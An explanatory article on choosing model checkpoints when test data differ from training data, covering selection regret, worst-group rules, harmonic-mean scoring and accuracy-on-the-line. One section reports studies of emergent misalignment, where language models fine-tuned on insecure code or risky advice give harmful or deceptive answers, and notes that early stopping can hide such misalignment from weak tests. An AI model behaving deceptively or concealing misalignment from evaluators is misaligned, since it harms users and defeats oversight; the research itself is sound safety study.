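# Choosing a model checkpoint when the test data differ from the training data

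## What is being chosen, and why the usual rule can fail

Checkpoint selection means choosing which saved version of a machine-learning model to keep from a training run. Most developers hold back some labelled data, score every saved version on them, and keep the one with the highest score. Good theory supports this rule when the model will later run on data that resemble the training data. When the later data differ, the theory no longer applies, and developers who follow the rule can end up with a version much worse than the best one they saved.

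### Training runs and what they leave behind

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. Training changes them in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes a loss (a measure of how poor the model's answers were) and adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers it. For classifiers and language models, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. An example adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1.

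During training, the program periodically saves a copy of the model's weights to disk, called a checkpoint. The ordered series of checkpoints from one run is a trajectory. Each checkpoint is a complete, usable model. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) describes the choice among checkpoints in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training a pretrained language model further on example inputs and desired outputs. A run leaves many checkpoints, and the developer typically keeps one. Keeping the last is the simplest policy and needs no extra data. Choosing by quality requires a score for each checkpoint being compared.

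Checkpoints have to be scored on examples that played no part in training, because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Developers therefore split their labelled data three ways, as *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) recommends. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare the checkpoints. They leave the test set untouched until the choice is final, then use it to estimate how good the chosen checkpoint is. They need a separate test set because the winner's validation score is biased upwards. Suppose five checkpoints are all truly 90 percent accurate. On a few hundred validation examples, their scores will vary around 90 percent by chance, and the highest will probably be above it.

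Early stopping also uses the validation score to decide how long to train. In the common version, the developer sets a "patience" of, say, three evaluations. If the score fails to improve three times in a row, training ends and the developer keeps the best checkpoint so far. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, distinguish this from post-hoc selection, in which training continues to its planned end and the developer then picks from all the saved checkpoints. The two procedures can give different results even with the same score, because a run that stops early never produces the later checkpoints.

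### Why the highest validation score is normally a safe choice

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, which means roughly the same source with the same mix of cases. They are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. The target distribution is the distribution of the data that the chosen checkpoint will be used on, or that its developers will judge it on. The usual rule is easy to justify in the textbook case, where training, validation and target data all share one distribution.

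It rests on a theorem that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove for any finite set of candidates. Take k checkpoints and n validation examples, drawn independently of the checkpoints from the distribution of interest. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every checkpoint's validation accuracy lies within

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

of its true accuracy on that distribution. Now let A be the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and B the one with the highest true accuracy:

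1. A's true accuracy is at least A's validation accuracy minus ε.
2. A's validation accuracy is at least B's, because A came top.
3. B's validation accuracy is at least B's true accuracy minus ε.

So A falls short of B by at most 2ε. The CMU lecture *Model Selection I, Mostly Cross-Validation* (2021) gives the same guarantee and calls it crude but informative. For five checkpoints, 10,000 validation examples and 95 percent confidence, 2ε is about 3.3 percentage points. A hundred times as many checkpoints would raise it only to about 4.5, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. The standard error of a 95 percent accuracy measured on 10,000 examples is only about 0.2 points, so in practice the pick is usually much closer to the best than this worst-case bound guarantees.

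The theorem has two conditions. The first is that the candidates must be independent of the validation set. If the validation score influences training, for instance because the developer lowers the learning rate whenever the score stalls, this condition fails and the proof does not apply. The second condition, the one that matters here, is that the validation examples must come from the distribution on which the developer wants high accuracy.

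Suppose the validation examples come from the training distribution and the target distribution is different. Step 2 still holds, since it only compares validation scores. Steps 1 and 3 still hold for in-distribution (ID) accuracy, but they no longer connect the validation score to accuracy on the target. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, describe this problem as bias. Without a shift, a held-out score matches future error on average, but this is no longer true when the input distribution changes. A larger validation set doesn't fix the problem, because shrinking ε only makes the estimate of ID accuracy more precise.

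The usual rule fails when some checkpoints lose more accuracy on the target than others, by enough to change which one is best. If every checkpoint lost exactly 20 points, their order would stay the same and the rule would still find the best one.

No rule that uses only ID data can restore the guarantee for every possible target distribution. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* with a small example. Two checkpoints disagree about one image, which the first labels "cow" and the second "camel". That image is the only input in each of two possible target distributions, but the right answer is "cow" in one and "camel" in the other. The ID data are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only these data cannot distinguish them, and whichever checkpoint it favours is wrong in one of them. Some rules may still work under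 particular kinds of shift, so it helps to know what kinds there are.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution over inputs x and their labels y can be described by how often each x occurs and which y goes with it, or by how often each y occurs and what its inputs look like. Researchers classify shifts by which of these parts changes and which stays the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the standard formulas side by side.

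In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from p(x) to q(x), but the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The contrast and brightness differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

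Label shift is the reverse case, in which the frequency of the labels changes from p(y) to q(y) but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) describes a medical example, where prevention makes an infection rarer but patients who have it show the same clinical picture. A checkpoint that leans towards diagnosing infection because half of the patients in its training data were infected will raise many false alarms in a population where one person in a hundred is infected.

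In a subpopulation shift, the same groups appear in training and in use, but in different proportions. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, distinguishes this from the case in which the target consists of wholly new domains. A change in proportions can reverse the ranking of two checkpoints. Suppose a satellite-image classifier is trained on images of which 90 percent come from region R and 10 percent from region S. The first checkpoint scores 95 percent on R and 60 on S, for an average of 91.5. The second scores 92 and 80, for an average of 90.8, so the first wins on ID validation data. If the target is half R and half S, the averages become 77.5 and 86, and the second wins, although neither checkpoint's accuracy within either region has changed. Because an average can hide poor accuracy on a small group, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy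 on whichever defined subgroup the model handles worst. Here it is 60 percent for the first checkpoint and 80 percent for the second.

In the last kind, a feature's link to the label changes. Cows stand on grass and camels on sand in most photographs, so a classifier can label most of them correctly from the background, but it may then mislabel a cow on a beach. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses cows and camels to explain spurious correlation. A spurious feature, here the background, predicts the label in the training data but either fails to predict it in the target data or predicts the opposite label. ID validation images carry the same association as the training images, so relying on the background hardly lowers a checkpoint's accuracy on them and may even raise it.

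The cow example is partly a subpopulation shift too, since cows on sand are a small group in training and a larger one in the target. *Change is Hard* (2023) notes that real datasets often contain several kinds of shift at once. The cow example is not a concept shift, in which the right answer for a given input changes, because a cow on a beach is still a cow. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates concept shift with the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States.

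### Selection regret

Comparing selection methods requires a measure of how much a choice loses. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which studies the choice among separate models, uses simple regret, the target accuracy of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one. When the candidates are checkpoints from a single run, this is selection regret. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) calls the same quantity "checkpoint-selection headroom", a name that fits because the better model is already saved and needs no further training.

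This invented trajectory has five checkpoints, and the OOD data are the target. Accuracies are percentages, and the other two columns are in percentage points.

| Training step | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | ID minus OOD | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 84 | 70 | 14 | 6 |
| 400 | 89 | 76 | 13 | 0 |
| 800 | 92 | 74 | 18 | 2 |
| 1600 | 94 | 69 | 25 | 7 |
| 3200 | 95 | 64 | 31 | 12 |

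ID accuracy rises throughout. OOD accuracy peaks at step 400 and then falls, as it might if later training relied increasingly on a spurious feature. A developer who follows the usual rule keeps step 3200, the worst of the five checkpoints for this target. Its target accuracy is 64 percent, compared with 76 percent for the best checkpoint, so the regret is 12 points. Choosing a checkpoint at random would have given an average regret of 5.4 points. Early stopping on ID accuracy would not have helped either, because ID accuracy improves at every save and stopping is never triggered.

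As the gap column shows, the gap between the two accuracies widens by 18 points between step 400 and step 3200. ID accuracy rises by only 6 points over the same steps, so OOD accuracy falls by 12.

Choosing step 400 means accepting an ID accuracy of 89 instead of 95. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the model is for. If it will only be used on data like its training data, the usual rule is the right one.

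Regret has limits as a measure. It compares a choice only with saved checkpoints, so a better model that existed briefly at step 500 but wasn't saved does not count. It also doesn't show whether the best checkpoint is any good. If all five scored 50 percent on the target, every choice would have zero regret. Kwon and colleagues point out that the same regret can be a small part of the spread between candidates on one task and a large part on another. In the table, 12 points is the entire spread. Computing regret also requires labelled target data, which developers often lack when choosing a checkpoint. Oracle selection, which picks the checkpoint with the best target score, gives zero regret by definition, and researchers mostly use it as a yardstick.

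OOD accuracy can also keep rising after ID accuracy has levelled off, so the table does not show that earlier checkpoints are always safer under a shift. Suppose that at the same five steps ID accuracy had been 84, 92, 95, 95, 95 and OOD accuracy 58, 63, 68, 72, 75. The last three checkpoints tie on ID accuracy. A developer who breaks ties by choosing the earliest, as Liu and colleagues do in their formal version of the usual rule, would keep step 800, where OOD accuracy is 7 points lower than at step 3200. Early stopping with a patience of one evaluation would have ended training at step 1600, before the best checkpoint was produced.

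## Turning the goal into a selection rule

Which checkpoint is best depends on the intended use. In the invented five-checkpoint trajectory, every checkpoint except step 200 is the right choice for some use. Step 200 never is, because step 400 has higher accuracy on both ID and OOD data. It helps to write the goal down as a formula before looking at the scores, because developers who have seen the scores can easily drift towards a formula that favours a checkpoint they already like.

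In the formulas below, A_ID(t) and A_OOD(t) are the ID and OOD accuracy of the checkpoint saved at step t. Goals other than accuracy, such as well-calibrated probabilities or a good starting point for more training, require other scores.

### A known target or a mixture

The simplest case is a single known target distribution from which the developer has labelled examples. The goal is then to

maximise A_T(t),

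where A_T(t) is accuracy on the target. This is the usual rule with a different validation set. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's guarantee applies again, because the validation examples now come from the distribution that matters.

Many models run on both kinds of data. A hospital might train a classifier on scans from its own machine and later use it on scans from a second machine too. If a share q of the inputs is OOD, the expected accuracy is

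(1 − q) · A_ID(t) + q · A_OOD(t),

and the goal is to maximise that. Here are its values for the five-checkpoint trajectory, with the highest in each column in bold.

| Training step | q = 0 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 77.0 | 70.0 |
| 400 | 89.0 | 86.4 | 82.5 | **76.0** |
| 800 | 92.0 | 88.4 | **83.0** | 74.0 |
| 1600 | 94.0 | **89.0** | 81.5 | 69.0 |
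| 3200 | **95.0** | 88.8 | 79.5 | 64.0 |

The developer doesn't need to know q exactly. Step 3200 is best when q is below 1/6, step 1600 between 1/6 and 2/7, step 800 between 2/7 and 0.6, and step 400 above 0.6. A developer who expects between a third and a half of the inputs to be OOD can keep step 800 without refining the estimate.

If mistakes on OOD inputs are more costly, they should count for more. When an OOD error costs c times as much as an ID error, minimising the expected cost is the same as maximising the mixture with q replaced by

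cq / (1 − q + cq).

With q = 0.2 and c = 4, this equals 0.5, so the selected checkpoint changes from step 1600 to step 800 even though the inputs are the same.

### A limit on lost ID accuracy

Sometimes nobody can estimate q, but the developer does know how much ID accuracy the users will give up. The goal is then to

maximise A_OOD(t), subject to A_ID(t) ≥ max A_ID − δ,

where max A_ID is the highest ID accuracy in the trajectory and δ is the permitted loss. With δ = 3 the floor is 92 percent. Steps 800, 1600 and 3200 meet it, and step 800 has the highest OOD accuracy of the three, at 74 percent. A δ of 1 gives step 1600, and a δ of 6 gives step 400.

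The hard floor is convenient, but it makes the choice sensitive to small errors in measured accuracy. When δ = 3, step 800 is exactly at the floor, so a measured ID accuracy of 91.9 instead of 92 would disqualify it. The rule would then select step 1600, which is 5 points worse on OOD data. A difference of 0.1 points is well within the noise of most validation sets, so it helps to compute the choice for a few nearby values of δ before relying on it.

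The constrained rule can also select a checkpoint that is not the best for any mixture. Suppose the run had also saved step 600, with 90.5 percent ID accuracy and 74.8 percent OOD accuracy. It is better than step 400 on ID data and better than step 800 on OOD data. But even at q = 0.6, its most favourable value, it scores 81.08 while steps 400 and 800 both score 81.2, so it is not the best for any q. With δ = 4.5, the constrained rule selects it.

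### The worst of several groups

A developer may have no idea what the proportions will be, or may object to one group of people bearing most of the errors. The usual goal in that case is to

maximise the minimum over g of A_g(t),

where A_g(t) is accuracy on group g. The groups can also be domains, such as hospitals or countries. *Change is Hard* starts from the mixture of groups that is least favourable to the model and asks for the model that does best under it. This amounts to the same goal, because an average can't be lower than its lowest component, so the least favourable mixture consists entirely of the worst group. If ID and OOD data are the two groups in the five-checkpoint trajectory, OOD accuracy is the lower one at every step and the choice is step 400.

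In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs that researchers use to test hair-colour classifiers, the smallest group makes up 0.9 percent of the training images. A checkpoint that misclassified every image in that group would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy on data with the same proportions.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that group labels matter most for selecting a model and much less for training it. *Change is Hard* cites their work as showing that worst-group test accuracy drops by over 20 points when the model is selected by average validation accuracy. *Just Train Twice* (2021) found the same pattern when tuning training settings. It compared methods designed to protect the worst group without group labels in the training data, and their worst-group accuracy on CelebA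 and on a dataset of bird photographs fell steeply when the settings were chosen by average validation accuracy. Adding group labels to the validation set takes less work than adding them to the training set, since the validation sets in those experiments were between a tenth and a half the size of the training sets.

Often even the validation set has no group labels. *Change is Hard* then uses worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any single class, which needs only the ordinary labels. The paper compared selection rules on models trained with many different algorithms, using each rule to choose a stopping point from validation scores recorded throughout training. Relative to oracle selection by worst-group accuracy, choosing by overall accuracy lost an average of 10.2 points of worst-group accuracy across all twelve datasets, while choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 2.4.

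The losses vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. These are the losses on eight of the datasets, next to the difference between the shares of the most common and the rarest class, both in percentage points.

| Dataset | Task | Difference in class shares | Loss, overall accuracy | Loss, worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | chest X-rays | 80 | 30.9 | 0.4 |
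| MIMICNotes | clinical notes | 81 | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| CelebA | hair colour | 70 | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| CivilComments | toxic comments | 65 | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| CXRMultisite | chest X-rays, two sources | 97 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Waterbirds | land or water birds | 54 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | chest X-rays | 20 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| MetaShift | cats or dogs | 13 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Most of the large losses occur where one class far outnumbers the other. About 90 percent of the CheXpert X-rays have the same label, so a checkpoint that gives that label to nearly every X-ray has high overall accuracy. Its worst-class accuracy is low, however, because it misclassifies most of the rarer class. On MetaShift, where the classes are almost equal in size, the choice of rule hardly matters.

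Choosing a checkpoint by worst-class accuracy still lost 6.9 points on CXRMultisite. That dataset deliberately draws 90 percent of its pneumonia patients from one X-ray collection and 90 percent of its healthy patients from another, so a classifier can use the source of the image as a shortcut. Worst-class accuracy can miss a group with low accuracy inside a large class. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cow images, 950 on grass and 50 on sand. A checkpoint that gets 98 percent of the grass images and 40 percent of the sand images right still has 95.1 percent accuracy on cows overall.

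*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) offers a way to find such groups. It takes a classifier known to rely on the spurious feature and sorts the validation images into cells by their true label and the classifier's prediction. Cows that this biased classifier labels as camels are mostly cows on sand, so they get their own cell. Each checkpoint's selection score, computed after every pass through the training data, is the average of its accuracies in the cells. With few classes, using the lowest cell accuracy worked better. The method can only protect groups that the biased classifier gets wrong in a distinctive way, so it would miss a second shortcut that the classifier never learned.

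The worst-group goal has its own drawbacks. In *Change is Hard*, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the precision for the class where it is lowest. In a diagnostic setting, this can mean finding more of the sick patients but also raising more false alarms. A developer who cares about false alarms has to include them in the formula. *Change is Hard* also points out that some users just want the highest overall accuracy, and selecting for the worst group harms them.

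### Combining two imperfect scores

All these rules assume that the developer can measure accuracy on the relevant data. Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, studied a case where training used all the labelled images, leaving none for validation. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, with 16 labelled photographs for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes. To build a substitute validation set, they searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, for captions containing the class names, and kept about 50 images per class. The results were noisy; a search for "lemon", for example, also found a lemon-yellow umbrella.

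Neither available score alone could identify the best checkpoints. Accuracy on the training images was highest at the last checkpoint, after 50 passes through the data (epochs). Accuracy on the retrieved images fell during fine-tuning, so it was highest for the original model. The checkpoints that performed best on the test data came between epochs 3 and 7.

The arithmetic mean of training accuracy and retrieved accuracy tends to select a late, overfitted checkpoint. It weights the two equally, but training accuracy is much easier to gain because the model can memorise 16 images per class. The mean is also the mixture formula with q = 0.5, so it can't select a checkpoint positioned like step 600.

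Wang and colleagues use a score they call gF1. For each checkpoint they compute two quantities:

- G = its training accuracy minus the lowest training accuracy in the trajectory
- P = its retrieved accuracy minus the lowest retrieved accuracy in the trajectory

The score is the harmonic mean of G and P, 2GP / (G + P). A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a large gain in training accuracy cannot make up for losing nearly all accuracy on the retrieved images. These invented numbers show the difference.

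| Epoch | Training accuracy | Retrieved accuracy | Arithmetic mean | G | P | gF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 82 | 41.0 | 61.5 | 10 | 5.0 | **6.7** |
| 10 | 90 | 39.5 | 64.8 | 18 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| 25 | 96 | 37.5 | 66.8 | 24 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 99 | 36.0 | **67.5** | 27 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean rises until the end of training, while gF1 peaks at epoch 3. The harmonic mean of the raw accuracies, without the minimum subtracted, would select epoch 10 in this example. In the real experiment, leaving out the subtraction lowered the chosen checkpoint's average OOD accuracy from 60.94 to 60.24 percent.

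Selecting the checkpoint by gF1 instead of keeping the last one raised ID accuracy on ImageNet from 72.32 to 72.58 percent and average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet from 59.33 to 60.94 percent. The OOD gain was larger when training also used retrieved images (a separate set from those used for validation), with accuracy rising from 59.51 to 63.28 percent. On two other benchmarks, Living17 and Entity30, the last checkpoint was better by up to 0.2 points on both ID and OOD data, so training does not always overfit.

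Wang and colleagues prove that the checkpoint with the highest harmonic mean is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other checkpoint is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The checkpoint with the highest arithmetic mean is also Pareto-optimal, and so is every checkpoint when one accuracy rises and the other falls at every step. The proof therefore gives little reason to prefer gF1 to the arithmetic mean, and the case for gF1 depends on the test results.

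The definition of gF1 also biases selection toward intermediate checkpoints. The checkpoint with the lowest training accuracy always scores zero, and so does the one with the lowest retrieved accuracy. If the two accuracies move steadily in opposite directions, gF1 can never select the first or last checkpoint, even if one of them is the best.

A second experiment shows why we still have to set the goal before choosing a selection rule. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, another pretrained image model, for 150 epochs and compared four rules for selecting a checkpoint.

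| Score used for selection | Epoch chosen | ID test accuracy | OOD test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 150 | 77.01 | 55.56 |
| Arithmetic mean | 47 | 77.40 | 57.80 |
| gF1 | 32 | 77.73 | 58.50 |
| Retrieved accuracy | 11 | 77.32 | 59.89 |

The checkpoint chosen by gF1 has the highest ID accuracy, but the one chosen by retrieved accuracy alone is 1.4 points better on OOD data. In the mixture formula, the gF1 checkpoint has the higher accuracy only when q is below about 0.23. Wang and colleagues note that gF1 weights its two parts equally and that the right weights may differ between tasks, but they don't offer a way to tune the weights without the validation data that their setting lacks.

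### The latest checkpoint without an unwanted behaviour

In the last kind of goal, the developer wants as much training as possible but will not accept some side effect. If H(t) measures the unwanted behaviour and h is the most the developer will tolerate, the rule is to

choose the largest t for which H(t) ≤ h.

This rule assumes that later checkpoints are better at the task. It suits fine-tuning that gradually weakens a model's safety behaviour, as fine-tuning for reasoning can.

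In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) applied a rule of this kind to emergent misalignment, an effect Betley and colleagues described in 2025. After fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, a language model may also give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. The selection data are strongly OOD because the training examples are programs, while the test prompts are about power, honesty and violence.

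Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They trained for one epoch of about 40 steps and generally repeated each run with a second random seed. As a control, they also fine-tuned each model on secure code, since any fine-tuning can make a model's answers somewhat worse. To test behaviour, they had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and another language model scored every completion from 0 to 10, with 10 as fully aligned. They measured harm as the control's average score minus that of the model trained on insecure code.

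By the end of training, 7 of 23 model-seed pairs had a statistically significant gap. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, had one with both seeds, and three more had one with a single seed. For these seven pairs, Schreiber and Goldstein worked backwards from the final checkpoint and stopped at the first one where the gap was not significant (p ≥ 0.05). They report that checkpoints were five steps apart, but the steps they chose are all multiples of four. With either spacing, the method locates the onset of harm only to within about a tenth of the run.

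They measured how much of the task a checkpoint had learned by how far the security of its code had moved from the original model's level toward the final checkpoint's.

| Model and seed | Share of task learned (%) | Chosen step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 100.0 | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 100.0 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 98.5 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 96.6 | 24 |
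| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 93.3 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 87.2 | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 75.1 | 12 |

The average is 93.0 percent, and five of the seven kept at least 90 percent. For DeepSeek-V3.1, four-fifths of the run added little or nothing to the skill and produced all of the detectable misalignment. These results are good evidence that a useful earlier checkpoint often exists. They are weaker evidence that the chosen checkpoints are harmless, because of the way the rule uses the significance test.

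A large gap can be non-significant if the measurement is noisy. Among the final checkpoints, the paper counted DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 100 as unaffected, with a gap of 1.34 points (p = 0.205), but counted Qwen3-235B as affected, with smaller gaps of 1.02 and 1.21 points (p < 0.001 for both). If the test was two-sided, a 95 percent confidence interval for the DeepSeek gap runs from roughly −0.7 to 3.4, which does not rule out serious harm. Llama-3.1-70B with seed 100 also counted as unaffected, but only narrowly, with a gap of 0.99 points (p = 0.051).

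The rule also rewards poor measurement, because a developer who scores fewer completions will find fewer significant gaps and so will declare later checkpoints safe. Searching through several checkpoints makes it more likely that a harmful one will pass. Suppose the last three are all harmful and the test detects the harm in each 80 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, the search would stop at a harmful checkpoint with a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

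A safer version requires evidence that the gap is acceptably small. The developer sets the largest acceptable gap, then chooses the latest checkpoint for which the upper end of the gap's confidence interval is below that limit. A small or noisy test therefore leads to an earlier checkpoint or to none.

Whichever version the developer uses, choosing a checkpoint with the 240 prompts makes them a validation set, so they no longer give an independent score. A fair estimate of safety needs new prompts, preferably of a different kind. Schreiber and Goldstein ran two other tests that show how much this can matter.

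One test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Thirteen model-seed pairs became significantly less truthful than their controls on it, compared with seven on the sentence completions. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200, the latest acceptable checkpoint was step 3 on TruthfulQA, with 5.9 percent of the task learned, but step 36 on the sentence completions. A developer who relied on the sentence completions would have kept a model that was already measurably less truthful.

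The other test used instructions meant to bring out bad behaviour in the chosen checkpoints. When told to be evil, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, closer to its secure-code control (36 percent) than to the fully trained model (74 percent). In Qwen3-235B, however, stopping early had mostly hidden the change. Under three such instructions, its chosen checkpoint gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time, compared with 21 to 27 percent for the control and 52 to 53 percent for the fully trained model.

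Comparing the model with the control shows the harm that insecure code adds, but not the harm that both kinds of fine-tuning cause. A developer who wants the model to stay as safe as it was before fine-tuning should also compare it with the original model. In practice, the developer may not have a control, since building one requires knowing what is wrong with the training data and having a clean version.

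Sometimes a training run has no good checkpoint. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. One had no acceptable checkpoint. The acceptable checkpoints from the other 11 kept an average of 38.6 percent of the learning, measured this time by the fall in training loss, and none kept 90 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein's explanation is that bad medical advice is too close to what the behaviour test measures, so a model can hardly learn to give it without becoming misaligned.

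In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for exceptions to this trade-off. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, then searched for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss was also better aligned. With 24 questions, they found apparent exceptions, with alignment advantages of up to 16 or 17 points on a 100-point scale. The advantages shrank as the number of questions grew. On one set of questions about harmful behaviour, the largest was 15.7 points with 24 questions, 4.9 with 100 and 2.1 with all 320. Most of the apparent advantage was noise, which the search had magnified by picking the largest difference.

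Across these runs, lower training loss went with worse alignment. That fits the medical results better than the insecure-code results, perhaps because risky financial advice is itself a kind of harmful advice. The two studies also measure learning differently. A model's skill at writing insecure code can level off while its training loss is still falling, and an earlier checkpoint from that interval loses little of that skill. Where skill and harm grow together, a selection rule can only decide how much harm to accept for more skill, and removing the harm requires a change to the training itself. Schreiber and Goldstein tried such a change with GPT-4o, for which OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the final model. Cutting the learning rate to 0.03 times the default removed 76.5 percent of the gap and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance.

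## Checking whether in-distribution accuracy is a good enough guide

Choosing a checkpoint for shifted data usually takes labelled examples of the shift, which can be expensive to collect. For many shifts, the usual rule of choosing the checkpoint with the highest in-distribution accuracy already picks a good one, so it makes sense to check first whether it does so here.

### The case for the usual rule

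*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) compared the ID and OOD accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. It plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, and for many shifts the points lay close to a rising straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

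| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | new photographs collected in the same way (CIFAR-10.1) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | new photographs collected in the same way (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images | later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras (pretrained models) | cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
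| iWildCam (models trained from scratch) | cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The fit is this close only after both accuracies are transformed. Miller and colleagues used the probit, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into about 1 and 97.7 percent into about 2. This stretches the top of the scale, so a rise from 94 to 99 percent becomes a step of 0.77, compared with 0.13 for a rise from 50 to 55 percent. The transform never changes the order of two accuracies, so it doesn't affect which checkpoint ranks first.

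For shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, Miller and colleagues conjecture that the OOD accuracy of any normally trained model is within 1 percentage point of the value predicted from its ID accuracy. If this also holds for checkpoints, the usual rule of choosing the one with the highest ID accuracy has a selection regret of at most 2 points, apart from noise in the validation score. This is because no other checkpoint has a higher predicted OOD accuracy, the chosen checkpoint can fall at most 1 point below its prediction, and the checkpoint with the highest actual OOD accuracy can be at most 1 point above its own.

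They also describe a simple model in which the line appears. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by a, multiplies their width by b, and adds a movement in a random direction. For a linear classifier that is independent of that direction,

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (a/b) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy),

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The slope is the same for every such classifier. But the result no longer applies if the shift acts on the very feature that the classifier relies on, such as the grass behind the cows.

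### Why a trend across models can fail within a run

Miller and colleagues tested networks after every epoch of training on CIFAR-10, and the checkpoints' accuracies lay on the same line as those of the finished models (R² = 0.99). The pattern also held on four other shifts. This is good evidence that longer training is safe under mild shifts, but it is less informative about the last few checkpoints, which are usually the ones developers choose between.

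The reason is the range of accuracies. Suppose the ID accuracies of a set of models are spread evenly from 55 to 95 percent, and each model's OOD accuracy is 10 points lower, plus or minus a random deviation of about 1 point. R² is then about 0.99. For the late checkpoints of one run, with ID accuracies spread evenly from 92 to 93 percent and deviations of the same size, R² falls to about 0.08, and ID accuracy is almost no help in choosing the best checkpoint for the target. Within a run, the deviations may also not be random. If the model relies more and more on a spurious feature, they become more negative as ID accuracy rises, and the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can turn negative.

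Under some shifts, ID and OOD accuracy are not linearly related even across models. One example is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, where the task is to detect whether an image contains tumour. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 percent ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50 percent (chance) to 95 percent at a new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

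It is hard to predict from the description of a shift whether in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy will be linearly related. Adding artificial fog to CIFAR-10 images gave a linear fit with an R² of 0.990, but adding random noise gave an R² of 0.44.

### Effective robustness

A model above the line does better on OOD data than its ID accuracy predicts. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured this advantage during training. They used effective robustness, a measure from earlier work by Taori and colleagues:

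ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)).

Here acc_in(f) and acc_out(f) are the ID and OOD accuracy of model f, and β is the OOD accuracy that a baseline of other models predicts from ID accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues fitted β with the logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale much as the probit does. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, their fit is

logit(β) = 0.8318 · logit(acc_in) − 0.4736.

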